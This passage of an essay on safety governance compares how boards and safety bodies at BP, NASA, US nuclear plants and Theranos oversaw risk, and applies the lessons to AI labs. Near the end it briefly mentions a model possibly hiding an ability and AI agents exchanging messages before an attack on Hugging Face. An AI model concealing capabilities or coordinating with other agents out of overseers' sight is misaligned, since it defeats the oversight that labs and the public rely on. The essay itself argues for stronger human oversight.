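Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe this duty of oversight. A lab whose board had no way of hearing about dangerous test results would look much like Boeing before 2019. But few laws specify how a lab must test a model or when it must hold one back, so directors who ignored a bad result could argue that they had only misjudged a business risk, not a legal one. California's power to fine labs that break their own safety frameworks might make some of those decisions a matter of legal risk, though it is unclear how a Delaware judge would treat them.

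### BP after Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel to examine how the company oversaw safety at its refineries. In a later digest of the case, the CSB described this as particularly significant among the 26 recommendations it made to nine organisations.

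*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) set out the findings in January 2007. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the 11-member panel. It included Frank Bowman, who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors; a union official who monitored refinery safety; a former head of safety at the chemical company DuPont; and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies how complex systems fail. An AI lab would struggle to assemble a group with as much relevant experience, because few people have spent a career making AI safe.

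The panel distinguished personal safety (falls, burns and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). CBS News quoted its finding that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were unlikely to explode. The directors had relied on what executives told them about process safety and had not made sure that the executives put an effective system in place. The refineries were in worse condition than the company believed.

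The panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately cut safety to save money, but federal investigators blamed "drastic cost-cutting" at the refinery, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). Both could be right, since executives can cut a budget without intending to make a plant dangerous. A board checking whether it is underfunding safety therefore needs to ask how budget cuts affected safety, as well as why executives made them.

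According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the panel recommended that BP's directors monitor safety at the US refineries themselves, publish a report every year, and hire an independent monitor for at least five years. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel, as the monitor. The board also had a committee of outside directors for safety, ethics and the environment.

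In April 2010, three years into Wilson's term, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Wilson's job was to monitor refineries, not drilling rigs. The board's committee covered the whole company but had no comparable monitor for drilling, and none of its members had made a career in offshore wells. Baker and colleagues had warned other companies not to assume that their own safety systems were sound, and that warning also applied to the rest of BP.

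The committee would also have had to act very quickly. On the day of the blowout, the crew and BP's representatives misread a pressure test that should have shown them oil and gas were entering the well. Everyone on the rig had the authority to stop work, but anyone who thought the test had gone well would have seen little reason to use it. Executives from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. BP had been misled by the same kind of figure at Texas City. Bowman joined BP's board later that year.

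### NASA's advisers and engineers

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts during a test in 1967. The panel has up to nine part-time members, mostly engineers, former astronauts and retired officers. They visit NASA's centres, question its staff and report to the head of NASA and Congress, but they cannot stop a launch. NASA supplies the panel with a small staff.

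A law that protects a safety panel may not protect its members from being replaced. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA replaced five of the nine members of its safety panel. Some of them thought they were replaced because they had warned about the shuttle's safety, while NASA said it wanted younger members with newer skills. In 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had chaired the panel, told Congress he had never been so worried about the shuttle. He had access and expertise and could speak in public, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

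The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the managers responsible for the schedule and budget also had too much control over safety. All the members of NASA's safety advisory panel resigned that September, after critics in Congress and elsewhere questioned whether it had any influence.

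The inquiry's main recommendation was an independent technical authority, a permanent body of engineers inside NASA. It alone would set technical requirements and grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Caputo's proposal for protected safety groups that report to an AI lab's board is similar in many ways.

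NASA's later arrangements still left the final decision with its administrator. In 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could come loose again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, which doesn't prove Griffin right, since dangerous flights usually do. But he had to overrule two named officials on the record, which is much harder than launching without hearing their objections.

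### Review boards and peer reviews at nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant's safety review board, one of several layers of review, typically combines the owner's senior managers with outside specialists, many of them retired from other plants or from the regulator. The members meet a few times a year, tour the plant, read its records and interview workers, then report to the executive in charge of the company's reactors. The executive usually does not have to follow their advice.

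The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) provides a second layer of oversight. The industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, its full-time staff and experienced people from other plants spend up to two weeks evaluating a site. INPO keeps the results confidential, which encourages workers to speak openly but gives the public little information. It cannot close a plant, but it has influence because it tells the heads of other nuclear companies who is doing badly, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Companies have a reason to care about each other's safety because one bad accident could turn the public against them all.

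INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then bluntly told the owner's leaders that the company's culture had to change, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure removed both executives, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, he was reinstated within five days.

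Several layers of oversight can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the pressurised water inside. The damage had been growing for years. The plant's review board, INPO's visitors and the federal inspectors based at the plant had all missed it. Boric acid deposits had been visible on the lid, but people had grown used to them.

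### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its directors at various times included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of defence, two former senators and several retired military officers. Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor of chemical engineering who had taught its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was an early director. Two later directors were doctors, the transplant surgeon Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William Foege. None of these directors had made a career of running a medical laboratory.

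A laboratory specialist would have known to ask Theranos to test the same blood on its own device and on an ordinary machine and compare the results. The company was running most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Robertson's scientific reputation may have done harm, because it reassured investors and employees about work outside his field. By the journalist John Carreyrou's account, Theranos also paid him about $500,000 a year as a consultant, so he lacked the independence people usually expect of an academic.

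Carreyrou also described an episode that resembles the OpenAI dismissal. In 2008, two executives told an earlier, smaller board, which included Robertson, that Holmes had been exaggerating the company's sales prospects. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours. She soon dismissed the two executives, which gave other employees good reason to keep quiet. By the end of 2013, Holmes's shares carried more than 99% of the votes, so the famous directors who came later could not have removed her.

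George Shultz's grandson Tyler worked in the laboratory and told him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. Carreyrou's reporting in *The Wall Street Journal* and a federal inspection exposed the problem. The inspectors examined the laboratory after another former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to their agency, and in January 2016 they found that its practices put patients in immediate danger. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

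### The cases side by side

| Overseer | Relevant expertise | Access to information | Staff | Power to stop work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's board before April 2019 | Four of 13 directors knew aerospace well | Whatever managers chose to send | None for airplane safety | Yes, but unused |
| Boeing's safety committee | Strong | Regular reports and prompt notice of incidents | A company safety organisation that also answers to the chief engineer | Through the full board |
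| BP's board committee before 2010 | Mostly from other industries | Managers' reports, plus a monitor's | The monitor, for US refineries only | Through the full board |
| NASA's advisory panel | Strong | Site visits and briefings | A few people, supplied by NASA | None |
| The technical authority proposed for NASA | Strong | Direct, as part of its daily work | Its own engineers, with separate funding | Could refuse exceptions to the rules |
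| Nuclear plants' review boards | Strong | Tours, records and interviews | Supplied by the plant's owner | Usually none |
| INPO | Strong | Up to two weeks on site | A large full-time staff | None, but it can raise a plant's costs |
| Theranos's board | Weak in laboratory medicine | Mostly what Holmes said | None | None in practice after 2013 |

NASA's panel and Boeing's safety committee both had plenty of expertise, so expertise alone does not separate the better overseers from the worse ones. The proposed technical authority stands out because its engineers would have seen the problems themselves and could have refused approval. OpenAI's safety committee has more power to stop work than most of the bodies in the table, but it has no known staff of its own, which makes it more like Boeing's directors than INPO.

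Outsiders often made the decision to halt operations. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 over Boeing's objections and limited its production in 2024. The nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom, and federal inspectors exposed problems at Theranos's laboratory. The directors of Boeing and of Peach Bottom's operator had the legal authority to act first. Theranos's directors also had it until they let the founder take it away.

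### What AI labs do not have

These industries have settled standards. A Boeing engineer could object to MCAS on the grounds that one faulty sensor should never bring down a plane, and any other aircraft engineer would have understood. A director needs no special training to ask whether a design follows that rule. AI developers have no equally accepted rule for how reliable a model must be before it can work unsupervised, or for how much evidence would show that it isn't hiding an ability. An expert on a lab's board may therefore have to argue for a standard and apply it in the same meeting, and executives who object can find another expert to disagree.

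Airlines, nuclear plants and medical laboratories also have regulators with inspectors. The nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every operating plant who can walk into the control room unannounced. Inspection doesn't guarantee safety, as Davis-Besse showed, and the FAA had let Boeing do much of its own checking. But an inspector gives worried employees someone to talk to and gives directors a second account of what is happening. No US agency stations inspectors inside AI labs. The outside testers that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 do part of this work, but they are there by agreement with the company and cannot order it to stop. A lab's board may therefore be the only body able to halt a dangerous model in time, whereas the FAA could also act if Boeing's directors did not.

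People in the older industries also know many of the ways their machines fail. Between 2004 and 2019 the FAA received more than 216 reports about failures of the type of sensor that MCAS relied on, so a director could have asked how often it failed and what happened next. OpenAI's staff had no such history to consult when they noticed the messages between agents before the Hugging Face attack. A director with 20 years in machine learning might not have recognised the danger either. A lab's overseers can't count on knowing in advance which results are dangerous, which is an argument for giving them the power to pause work while someone finds out what a strange result means.
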